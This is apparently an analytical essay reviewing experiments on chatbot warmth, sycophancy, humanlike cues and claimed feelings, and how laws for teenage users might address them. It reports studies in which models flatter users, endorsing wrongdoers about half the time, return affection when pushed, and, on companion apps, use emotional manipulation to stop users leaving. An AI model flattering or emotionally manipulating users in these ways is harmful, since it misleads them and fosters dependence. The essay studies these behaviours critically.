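At λ = 0 the model behaves as its developer released it. The trials used five doses, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm and sociable). In a separate check with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose and stayed about equally coherent. The dose was hard to override. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, models that relied on written instructions shifted by around four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

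Most of the results below compare the two warm doses combined with the two cold doses combined. A law against relationship-seeking would presumably leave teenagers with a neutral chatbot rather than a cold one, so its effects, if it worked, would probably be smaller than these.

### Four weeks with a warm chatbot

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
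| The chatbot is likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| It understands me | +10.3 |
| I feel sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| I rely on it | +2.7 |
| I am comfortable telling it personal things | +2.5 |
| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| It is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| AI really is conscious, or has feelings | +4.9 |

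In the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. People got a little bored with the warm chatbots and grew to like the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations, which is when warmth is most appealing.

By contrast, attachment rose, with sadness at the end of the week's conversations increasing by about 2 points a week in every condition and slightly faster with the warm chatbots. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them declined over the month, and it declined faster in the warm conditions. Time spent talking may itself matter a good deal for attachment. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found over five days that closeness to a chatbot depended more on repeated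 exposure than on personalisation.

The researchers interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. A gambler, for example, can keep wanting to play long after the game has stopped being fun. The researchers think warm chatbots start to separate wanting from liking in the same way.

That reading calls for caution, because the rise in sadness came mostly from the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot, and people are often sorry when something ends. The one test of behaviour was also less clear than the ratings. At the end of the study, participants could finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. In all, 44% said goodbye, and the rate was highest for a moderately warm version, but the warm chatbots as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. Some people said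 goodbye to the coldest version and felt worse as a result.

The trial found no clear effect of warmth on emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined questions on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The effect on social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, so a month of warm conversation probably did the average adult little good or harm. People did feel slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect also faded.

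A month with a warm chatbot changed participants' views about AI in general, including whether it can feel pain or pleasure, though most still thought that AI was not really conscious. A single session had no such effect. If beliefs like these shift in adults within four weeks, it seems worth studying how they change in twelve-year-olds over a year.

### The moderate dose has the largest effect

More warmth did not always produce more attachment. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of this form to their results:

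outcome = *a* + *b*λ + *c*λ² + *d*λ³

For engagement and attachment, *b* was positive while *c* and *d* were negative. At λ = 0.5, only a quarter of *c* and an eighth of *d* count against the positive term, but at λ = 1 both count in full, so the curve rises and then falls. Engagement, attachment, the sense of the chatbot as a friend and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a dose of about 0.5. The researchers compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human, and suggest that gushing emotion and invented life stories put people off.

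Under a law that forbids only the most extreme warmth, a company could comply by turning its chatbot down from 1 to 0.5, but on these results its users would become more attached. Chatbots on the market are already close to the dose at which attachment peaks. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was rising by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28.

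The peak's position is approximate because the curve passes through only five doses. It could also differ for adolescents. They liked the best-friend chatbot in Kim's experiment even though it was quite gushing, but they had no moderately warm chatbot to compare it with.

### One more person in 23

According to this trial's estimate, for every 23 people who talk to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more develops a pattern that the researchers associate with dependency.

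For each participant, Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends over the month. One was in liking, meaning how likeable and engaging the person found the chatbot. The other was in wanting, meaning how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended. People whose liking fell while their wanting rose fitted the dependency pattern, and 23% of all participants did. The figure of 23 people is a separate number and comes from this formula:

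number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share with the warm chatbots − share with the cold chatbots)

A result of 23 means a difference of about 4.3 percentage points, or roughly 25% of people with warm chatbots compared with 21% of people with cold ones.

About a fifth of people showed the pattern even with a chatbot designed to be unfriendly. The main analysis counted only the direction of each trend, so someone who became slightly sadder and slightly less charmed would qualify. The pattern doesn't show whether a person could stop or whether they saw their friends less, so it is far from enough to establish emotional dependence. The statistical evidence is also modest, with a *p*-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test, equivalent to about 0.05 on the more usual two-sided test.

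"Number needed to harm" is a standard medical term, but no one has shown any harm here, so the estimate is better read as an early warning. The difference is larger when warmth is combined with personal subjects. One more person in 11 showed the pattern after a month of emotional conversations with a warm chatbot than after political conversations with a cold one.

### What people talk about

The same trial randomly assigned half the participants to choose from a menu of personal topics, such as health, careers and relationships, and the other half to debate UK policy with the chatbot. The subject mattered at least as much as warmth for several outcomes. Compared with the policy debates, personal conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points (about three times the effect of warmth), the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points, and comfort with sharing personal things by 6.7 points.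 The gaps in reliance and comfort with sharing widened over the four weeks.

Some of the gap in reliance may come from the questions used to measure it. One was whether participants wished they could talk to the chatbot about problems or decisions between sessions. Someone who has been discussing a divorce has more reason to say yes than someone who has been discussing a tax.

People in the emotional conversations finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than people in the political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues then compared both groups with people who had only one session. The political group had improved by 0.09 standard deviations and the emotional group had not changed, so they suggested that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful. This comparison is at most weak evidence, because people were not randomly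 assigned between the two trials and there is no obvious reason why discussing government policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

A rule about a chatbot's style would not cover the subject of the conversation. A teenager who tells a plain, neutral chatbot about a breakup every night might come to rely on it more than a teenager who gets homework help from a very friendly chatbot. Nobody has made that comparison with teenagers, but the results in adults make it plausible.

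### Why a bundled dose can't rank its ingredients

This trial can't show which ingredient of relationship-seeking causes attachment, however many people it enrolled, because every ingredient rises and falls with λ.

Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that a dose of λ brings with it *p*λ units of humour, *q*λ of simulated emotion and *r*λ of flattery. Suppose also that one unit of each adds *h*, *e* and *f* to attachment. Then:

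attachment = (*ph* + *qe* + *rf*) × λ

The trial can estimate only the total of the terms in brackets, and infinitely many combinations of *h*, *e* and *f* would give the same total. Humour might account for the whole effect, or simulated emotion might. One ingredient could even reduce attachment while the others more than offset the reduction. A curved relationship would complicate the algebra, but the problem would remain.

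When Kirk and colleagues gave the steered model standard tests for sycophancy, its score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at a dose of +1.5. The trials used a slightly narrower range of doses. They note that other research has also found that training a model to be warm made it more sycophantic. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore come from being agreed with.

To separate the effects of warmth and agreement, researchers have to vary the two independently, which takes at least four chatbots: warm and agreeable, warm and critical, plain and agreeable, and plain and critical.

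### Agreement without warmth

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 804 American adults, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They used four disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person and read one reply from an AI system, which either endorsed or criticised what they had done, in either a warm, humanlike tone or a neutral, machinelike one.

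The system's agreement affected people's judgements much more than its tone did. On a seven-point scale, people who read an endorsement felt about 2 points more in the right and were about 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. A warm tone made no detectable difference to either judgement, and it didn't make people trust the system more or want to use it again. The only significant effect of tone was that agreement raised people's belief in the system's integrity less when the system was warm.

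The researchers then had another 800 adults each discuss a conflict from their own life with a chatbot over eight rounds, which is closer to real use. Those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up feeling about 1 point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. These effects are smaller than in the imagined disputes, as one might expect when people already have settled views about their own quarrels. In the preprint of this work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked about ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid upsetting people.

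A further experiment, with 801 adults, tested whether it helps people to know that a reply comes from AI. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that AI had, but AI wrote every reply. People trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, yet replies that agreed with them shifted their judgement to a similar degree either way. This suggests that a disclaimer may not protect teenagers from flattery, though it may still change how close they feel to the chatbot.

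Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from the same forum, all ones where readers had sided against the writer. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the non-sycophantic chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, so the difference between the groups could come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both. The researchers had considered a neutral reply but found that people often took it as agreement.

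### Three weeks of being agreed with

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Both had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, but the sycophantic chatbot actively supported the user's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking the user's side or opposing it. The five studies enrolled 3,075 American adults in total.

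The longest study randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The suggested topics were mostly things a good friend might question, such as cutting off contact with someone or neglecting sleep.

People normally said they would rather take a personal problem to friends and family than to AI. That preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used a sycophantic chatbot than among those who used a neutral one. People in the sycophantic-chatbot group also came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

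Participants were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent just as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues think that the chatbot raised the standard against which people judged their friends. Their data fit this explanation, since the drop in satisfaction accompanied the narrowing gap in feeling understood. But the drop is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory, so another team should replicate the finding before anyone bases a law on it.

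A shorter study in the same paper had broadly similar results. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 adults thought about discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. A teenager who feels that way might never tell a parent about it.

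In a study of another 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral chatbot did. This adds to the suspicion that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot they used for comparison. It doesn't contradict the experiments on apologies, though, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right oneself.

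Flattery may also keep its appeal for longer than charm does. Over three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, feelings of being understood declined over four weeks. The difference in appeal is only a guess, because the chatbots, questions and topics were all different. But it is plausible, since people tire of invented anecdotes and probably don't tire of being told they were right in a family disagreement.

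Participants with weak social networks reacted much like everyone else, as did those who had trusted AI more to begin with. So if flattery is harmful, a company can't solve the problem by identifying a vulnerable minority. Letting users choose is also unlikely to work. When 500 adults tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful.

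This study separates flattery from warmth less cleanly than its design implies. To produce neutral replies, the researchers had a second model remove validating and affirming language from a first draft. But many people would call a validating phrase such as "It makes sense that you're hurt" warm as well. The earlier experiment, which varied tone and agreement independently, is better evidence that agreement itself matters, though the longer trial better shows the effects of agreement over time.

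### Plain agreement may be more convincing

If warmth and agreement can be separated, a rule could remove one and leave the other. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) gives some indication of the possible effects. In the study, 224 American adults discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot either complimented the user or kept a neutral tone, and either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides.

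Compliments made people feel more like somebody was there, but combining them with agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic. On a seven-point authenticity scale, the complimentary chatbot scored 3.55 when it adopted the user's opinion and 4.03 when it presented both sides. The neutral chatbot scored 4.09 when it agreed and 3.71 when it presented both sides. People seem to notice flattery when it comes with gushing praise but miss it when the tone is neutral.

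The effect was small, the topic was hardly personal, and participants rated the complimentary chatbot only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one. I would not give this result much weight if it were the only evidence.

It does match the one effect of tone that Cheng and colleagues found, which was that people trusted agreement less when it came in a warm tone. If both are right, a law that removed compliments but left the agreement could make flattery more persuasive.

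### Writing a rule against flattery

All of these sycophancy experiments enrolled adults. Adolescents may well react more strongly, because they are sensitive to approval and have had less practice at telling when a friend is humouring them. They also see the same small group of people at school every day, so failing to apologise after a quarrel could hurt them more. These are guesses, but a trial in teenagers that varied a chatbot's warmth and its agreement with the user independently could test them.

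Flattery is also harder to define than warmth. A regulator can recognise "I'm always here for you" as warm from the words alone, but whether "you did the right thing" is flattery depends on what the user did. A teenager who refused to get into a car with a drunk driver should hear that they were right, and a chatbot that withheld agreement to be safe would be giving bad advice.

Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to audit their models before release, using measures such as the share of replies that endorse the user's behaviour. That measure works for the Reddit disputes because thousands of readers have already judged who was in the wrong. An audit for minors would need a similar collection of arguments with parents, friends and teachers, but adults and teenagers might judge those arguments differently.

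## Names, faces, voices and the word "I"

A regulator can check whether a chatbot has a human name or face much more easily than whether it flatters people. But these cues may have little effect, since the average effect in Klein's meta-analysis was small. That average also covers social responses such as rapport, not emotional dependence, so even a large effect would not have shown whether the cues make people dependent, which is the main question for legislators.

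An average or a single experiment can also combine cues that matter with cues that do nothing. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people "drove" an autonomous vehicle. They trusted it more when it had the name Iris and a recorded human voice than when it had no voice of its own. The name may have contributed, or the voice alone may account for the whole difference.

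### What each cue might do

A name and a face suggest a stable individual. A user can go back to "Luna", tell a friend about her and miss her, which would be odd with an unlabelled text box. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) classes names and pictures as cues that people process quickly and by association, and a chatbot's writing style as a cue they process more deliberately.

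A voice adds tone and a sense of presence. Listeners infer gender, age and ethnicity even from a synthetic voice, according to research that Cohn and colleagues review.

The word "I" implies a speaker with a point of view. Freire and colleagues argue that grammar encourages this impression, because the subject of a verb such as "say" is normally someone who means something by their words. They use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind text that is coherent, responsive and self-referential, and compare it to seeing faces in clouds. If they are right, the impression comes from the language as a whole, and removing "I" may not weaken it much.

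However, *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) cites studies in which humanlike visuals made people disclose less about themselves in sensitive settings such as counselling. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because nobody is there to judge might say less to one with a realistic face.

### "David" and "bot#156"

Reani and colleagues varied three cues separately in a simulated financial adviser. Its name was either "David" or "bot#156", its picture was either a photo of a person or an image of a computer, and its style was either friendly, with small talk, or distant and procedural. The style also included non-verbal signals such as the timing of replies. Each of 1,256 adults used one of the eight resulting versions and rated how human it seemed on a seven-point scale.

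The researchers measured the effect of the name by comparing the average rating of the four "David" versions with that of the four "bot#156" versions. Both groups had the same mix of pictures and styles, so the effects of those cues cancelled out. The same method works for the picture and the style.

| Cue | Humanlike version | Machinelike version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.29 |
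| Picture | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.20 (borderline significance) |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.01 (not significant) |

The name made practically no difference to how human the adviser seemed. With about 600 people on each side of the comparison, and given how widely the ratings varied, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of a quarter of a point. Even the style had only a modest effect, and the eight versions together accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in ratings.

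David's name and photo also did not make an adviser that wrote like a machine seem more human. The fully humanlike version scored 0.57 points above the fully machinelike one and 0.65 points above a version that had his name and photo but a machinelike style.

None of the three cues significantly changed people's trust in the adviser's competence or goodwill. Yet people who saw the adviser as more human trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for competence and 0.59 for goodwill. Reani and colleagues interpret this to mean that design affects perceived humanness, which in turn affects trust. A simpler explanation is that some people are more inclined than others both to see a machine as human and to trust it, and a ban on human names wouldn't change that inclination.

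A financial adviser is very different from a companion, though. The researchers picked an ordinary name, "David", for a single session, while a teenager on a companion app may choose a character from a favourite series, whose name and history they already know. The experiment also didn't measure attachment.

### Faces and invented owls

Other experiments also suggest that appearance matters less than language or social behaviour. In *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism*, a web experiment on health chatbots, humanlike wording raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed from 3.76 to 4.83. A moderately humanlike appearance made the chatbot seem friendlier and more sociable than a less humanlike one, but only when its wording was machinelike. That is roughly the reverse of the financial experiment, where the name and photo added nothing to machinelike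 wording. This inconsistency makes it hard to write a general rule about appearance.

*Exploring user experience and performance of a tedious task through human–agent relationship* measured how close people felt to a virtual agent, an outcome nearer to attachment. A more humanlike appearance had no significant effect on the relationship, but more positive social responses made people feel closer. Style also looks important in correlational work. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, found that warmth and apparent understanding predicted closeness across more than 2,000 interactions.

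Brandt and Wang tested the effect of a companion chatbot's appearance. They randomly assigned 162 American adults to three groups for a ten-minute chat. One group's chatbot had no picture, and another group chose one of seven ready-made animal pictures. The third group typed a description, such as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses", and an image generator drew it.

People who invented their own avatar reported more rapport than people who picked a ready-made one (3.96 versus 3.53 out of 5). Brandt and Wang attribute this to creative control, since people tend to value things more when they helped make them. In an exploratory analysis, they found that people with ready-made avatars talked more about the AI system itself, which might have made the conversation less personal.

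But neither group differed significantly from the people who had no picture, whose average must have been between the two. A ban on avatars would leave teenagers with no picture, so these comparisons are the relevant ones for legislators, and they showed no clear effect.

The rapport result is also fragile. Rapport was the only one of seven outcomes on which the avatar groups differed significantly, and its *p*-value of 0.013 would not be significant after a strict correction for seven tests. But the experiment was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a small benefit of having an avatar. All the ready-made avatars were animals, so the experiment did not test human faces.

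### When the chatbot copies the user

In the same experiment, Brandt and Wang also tested style matching, a humanlike behaviour that users can't see directly. People in conversation tend to match each other's use of small words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, and pairs who match more closely often get on better. For about half the participants, software analysed the user's last five messages and instructed the chatbot to match their style. The other participants had a chatbot that kept to one friendly, moderately formal style.

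People found the chatbot that copied them less satisfying, less personal and less human than the steady one. They also rated it less adaptive (3.74 out of 5, compared with 4.14), although analysis of the conversations showed that it kept up the matching better over time.

Brandt and Wang suggest that small shifts in style from one reply to the next made the chatbot feel inconsistent. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the mimicry may just have been clumsy, because it relied on a new instruction for every reply. If they are right, a consistent manner may do more than a picture to make a chatbot feel like a particular individual. Users might then still recognise the same character from the way it writes, even if a company removed its name and avatar.

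### Swapping "I" for "the system"

Cohn and colleagues isolated the effect of the word "I" in an experiment with 2,165 American adults. Participants asked what looked like a language model 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, but some saw them introduced with "Here's what I found" and others with "Here's what the system found".

Using the word "I" had no effect on how human the system seemed or on its overall trustworthiness, but it did affect some ratings of particular answers. With "I", answers about medication seemed more accurate and less risky to rely on, while answers about careers seemed less accurate and riskier. The reason for this difference isn't obvious, so neither result is a good basis for a rule.

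This was a very weak test of the word "I", because it changed only the introduction to each answer and the rating questions referred to "the system" in both conditions. "I found three recipes" is also very different from "I was thinking about you", and companion chatbots are more likely to say the second. The transparent chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment with adolescents also avoided "I", but it differed from the relational one in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the pronoun.

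Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used the same manipulations in a later study, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, and also found no general effect of "I". Some of the 1,530 adults in this study may also have been in the earlier one, so it is safer not to count it as an independent replication.

In the same study, adults aged 18 to 26 rated the system as less human and less trustworthy than older generations did. This is evidence against the idea that younger people are always quicker to see a machine as a person. However, the youngest adults did not respond to the pronoun or the voice any differently from older adults, and the finding is weak evidence about how a 13-year-old responds to a companion chatbot.

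Companies could probably comply with a rule against "I". Cohn and colleagues note that Apple's design guidance for its voice assistant Siri included advice to avoid personal pronouns. But today's chatbots use the word constantly. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted humanlike behaviours in GPT-4o's conversations with simulated users, and first-person pronouns were so much more common than other signs of personhood that the researchers plotted them separately. A ban would therefore change nearly every conversation, including ones about algebra, and neither pronoun experiment detected a benefit.

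### Four weeks with a voice

A voice seems to make a system more humanlike, at least slightly. In the 2024 experiment, half the participants heard the answers in a synthetic female voice as well as reading them. These participants rated the system's humanlike qualities higher, by less than one point out of 25, and judged the answers more accurate even though the words were identical. They did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall. The later study found the same increases in perceived humanness and accuracy across all four generations.

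The trial by Fang and colleagues, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, gives much better evidence on whether a voice makes people dependent. Its 981 adult participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. Some used text, and others used voice mode with either an engaging personality, which was livelier than ChatGPT's default, or a neutral one, which was more professional and emotionally distant.

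The researchers also assigned each participant to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. This made nine groups averaging 109 people each, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion report.

Both the chatbot and the people behaved differently in conversations across conditions, but the researchers detected no significant effect of the format on loneliness, dependence or the other outcomes.

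The trial could have missed small effects. Each of the three formats had roughly 327 users, enough for a simple comparison between formats to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations most of the time. A comparison of two of the nine groups, such as personal conversations by text and by engaging voice, would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The result is therefore evidence against a large average effect of voice over a month, but it does not rule out a small effect or one limited to particular conversations.

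Heavy use was correlated with worse outcomes whether people typed or talked to the chatbot. People who trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially attracted to it also tended to be more dependent on it and to report more problematic use, though this is also a correlation.

A voice could still do harm indirectly, by keeping people talking for longer. If an engaging voice greatly increased use, and greater use made people much lonelier, the people assigned to that voice should have ended the month lonelier than the text users. The trial detected no such difference, so either the voice added little to people's use, the extra use did little harm, or both effects were too small for a trial of this size to find.

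The trial also tested ChatGPT with a voice, not a companion with a face, a backstory and a romantic role. A voice might matter more when it belongs to a character the user already cares about.

### Does a name alone create attachment?

None of these experiments shows that a name creates attachment. The only one that tested a name on its own measured perceived humanness and trust, and the name changed neither. This makes it less likely that a name creates attachment by making the program seem human. But a name could create attachment more slowly, by giving the user a particular character to come back to, and a one-session experiment would not detect that.

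Everyday observation is a poor guide to whether names create affection, because affection can also lead people to use a name. Cohn and colleagues cite a study of customer reviews of the Amazon Echo, a smart speaker. People who treated it more like a friend or family member were more likely to call it "Alexa" or "she" than "Echo" or "it", but their affection may have come before their use of the name.

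Telling someone that they are talking to a human is a much stronger cue than a name. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Someone who knows that "David" is a chatbot is in a different position from someone who thinks David is a man. There is therefore better evidence for stopping chatbots from passing as human than for taking away their names.

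Some teenagers may lose track of the difference between a chatbot and a person. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, users treated characters as partners, parents or caregivers, and some had trouble remembering whether an interaction had been with a chatbot or a human. But besides having names, these characters had roles and took part in emotionally vivid role-play, so the posts can't show what the names contributed.

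The experiments on "David", avatars, "I" and voice all enrolled adults. Researchers could give teenagers the same companion for a month, named for half of them and unnamed for the rest, and then ask how they would feel about losing it. This would test attachment directly and be far simpler to run than a trial of warmth, because the two versions would differ by a single word.

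## Claimed feelings and appeals to stay

A rule against all emotional language would forbid ordinary sympathy as well as emotional blackmail. Drafters need to treat at least four kinds of statement separately.

| Kind of statement | Example | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the user's feeling | "That sounds hard" | Nothing about the chatbot |
| Claiming a feeling | "I'm proud of you" | The chatbot has emotions |
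| Claiming to be alive | "I'm as real as you are" | Somebody is there |
| Using a claimed feeling to influence the user | "I'll be sad if you go" | The user is responsible for how the chatbot feels |

The first kind requires no inner life. Anyone can read in a leaflet that grief is exhausting without concluding that the leaflet is grieving.

These kinds of statement overlap in practice. "I'm sorry to hear that" is literally a claimed feeling, but most people use it as a polite formula. "I'm proud of you" is also praise, so it may work partly as flattery. "I missed you" is a greeting when a user comes back, but closer to a reproach when the user is trying to leave. Ferrario and colleagues found little research connecting the effects of humanlike cues to concrete guidance for designers or regulators.

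### A chatbot that complained about dust

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, tested emotional language separately from two other humanlike features. They had 244 adults label 20 pictures with a chatbot's help, deciding for example whether a picture showed a cat or an owl. The chatbot suggested the right label for the first 12 pictures and the wrong one for the last eight. It then apologised and, over four rounds of conversation, blamed its working conditions, including poor cooling, dust and long hours.

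The experiment had eight versions, as did the experiment with the financial adviser called David. The chatbot was either "Jamie", with a cartoon silhouette of a person, or "AI-Bot-002", with a picture of a robot. It either expressed sadness, self-blame and helplessness or described the same problems flatly, and it either used emojis or didn't. Each version had only about 30 participants, but the same method of comparison let the researchers use all 244 to measure each feature's effect.

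| Outcome | Emotional language | Human name and picture | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seems to have a mind (1 to 7) | +1.44 | +0.43 | +0.45 |
| Sympathy for it (1 to 7) | +1.51 | +0.63 | not significant |
| Trying to see things from its side (1 to 5) | +0.62 | +0.24 | not significant |
| Willingness to help it (1 to 5) | +0.35 | not significant | not significant |
| Comforting it in conversation (share of variation explained) | 4.8% | 2.4% | 7.1% |

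Emotional language had the largest effect on every outcome except comforting, which emojis affected more. That is odd, because emojis did not significantly increase sympathy. People may just have matched the chatbot's chatty tone.

Users also gave the chatbot little comfort. Raters scored each message from 1 to 9, and scores up to 3 meant no emotional support. Converted back from the logarithms that Li and colleagues reported, the typical score was about 3.0 with emotional language and 2.2 without it. Even with all three humanlike features, the typical score was about 4.4, roughly the level of telling the chatbot not to worry because everyone makes mistakes.

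Helping or comforting a chatbot is prosocial behaviour. It is different from dependence, which means needing something from the chatbot. A participant could console Jamie and then forget about it, and a person who relies on a chatbot every night could still be rude to it. The experiment is better evidence about pity than about affection, because the session lasted about 20 minutes and the feelings the chatbot claimed to have were about dust rather than the user.

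A chatbot that asks a user to stay for the chatbot's sake appeals to the user's pity. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that some companions are designed to seem needy, as if they depended on the user's daily visits, and that users may feel obliged to look after them constantly. It cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. But the participants came from social media groups for companion users, and this link doesn't show how much a chatbot's neediness contributes to dependence.

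### Do people believe that a chatbot feels?

Personal disclosure seems to bring people closer to a partner they believe is human. Kleinert et al. had students exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with an unseen partner. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships than the human partners' answers did, and students felt closer to partners who used more of these words (correlation 0.24). The researchers did not vary disclosure independently, though, and the answers to the personal questions came from only six human partners and six characters invented by the AI. The students believed every partner was human, so the study doesn't show how people respond when they know that a machine is claiming to have feelings.

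Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, came closer to that question. They recruited adults at places such as community fairs, shops and a museum, and gave them 15 minutes with Jackie, a companion on the Replika app. Before the session, half the participants read that Jackie's warmth came from a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half read that no mind or emotion was behind it.

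The description made only a modest difference. People who read that Jackie had a mind were somewhat less sceptical about feeling in tune with it, but no more likely to think that it could inspire or improve them. Most participants doubted from the start that AI can feel. On a seven-point scale, they rated AI's ability to do things such as plan and remember at 4.24 on average, and its ability to feel at 2.31. After the conversation, they rated Jackie's ability to feel at 2.29.

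These adults were hard to persuade, at least in 15 minutes. But the researchers used a paragraph they had written themselves, and a companion's own claim during an intimate conversation may be more convincing. Longer exposure may also matter, since a month of warm conversation shifted adults' beliefs about AI consciousness in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

### Users who ask for affection

Often the user brings up feelings first. A lonely person might ask a homework chatbot whether it enjoys their talks, get a friendly answer, and ask for a little more next time.

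In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play four invented adults, including a computer science student and a recently widowed man, in conversations with chatbots. Each conversation began with something ordinary, such as a question about homework. In the tests of attachment, the simulated user next thanked the chatbot more warmly than its help warranted, then described a genuine connection with it, and finally treated it as one of the most important relationships in their life. In other tests, the user attributed a mind to the chatbot or handed decisions over to it. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges with eight models from four companies.

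Two language models, one of which had also played the users, then judged every reply. The criteria included whether the chatbot accepted feelings the user attributed to it, returned affection, or showed distress when a session was ending. According to the main judge, all eight models became more accepting of humanlike attributions and more affectionate when users pushed for it. Six of the eight showed a significant overall increase when users applied all three kinds of pressure at once.

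The two judges reached opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons, so the size of these increases is uncertain. They agreed, however, on how the models ranked. Models from the same company behaved fairly similarly and differed more from other companies' models, which suggests that a company's training choices considerably influence whether its chatbot claims to return a user's love.

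A regulator might therefore learn little from asking a chatbot once whether it has feelings. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier test, AnthroBench, that looked for 14 humanlike behaviours in five-turn conversations. For nine of them, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn. Neither test directly measured how chatbots answer a 13-year-old who asks to be loved. Singh and colleagues excluded minors because judging replies to a child by a different standard would have complicated the comparison.

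### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the window. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of some sets of the longest conversations. The company can tell from a farewell that it is about to lose the user's attention.

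To find out how companions respond to a goodbye, the researchers had a language model chat briefly with one and then send a message such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps. Two of the researchers then read the replies and marked those that used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
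| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation; including it lowers the average to about 31%. These replies came after only four exchanges with a new user, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

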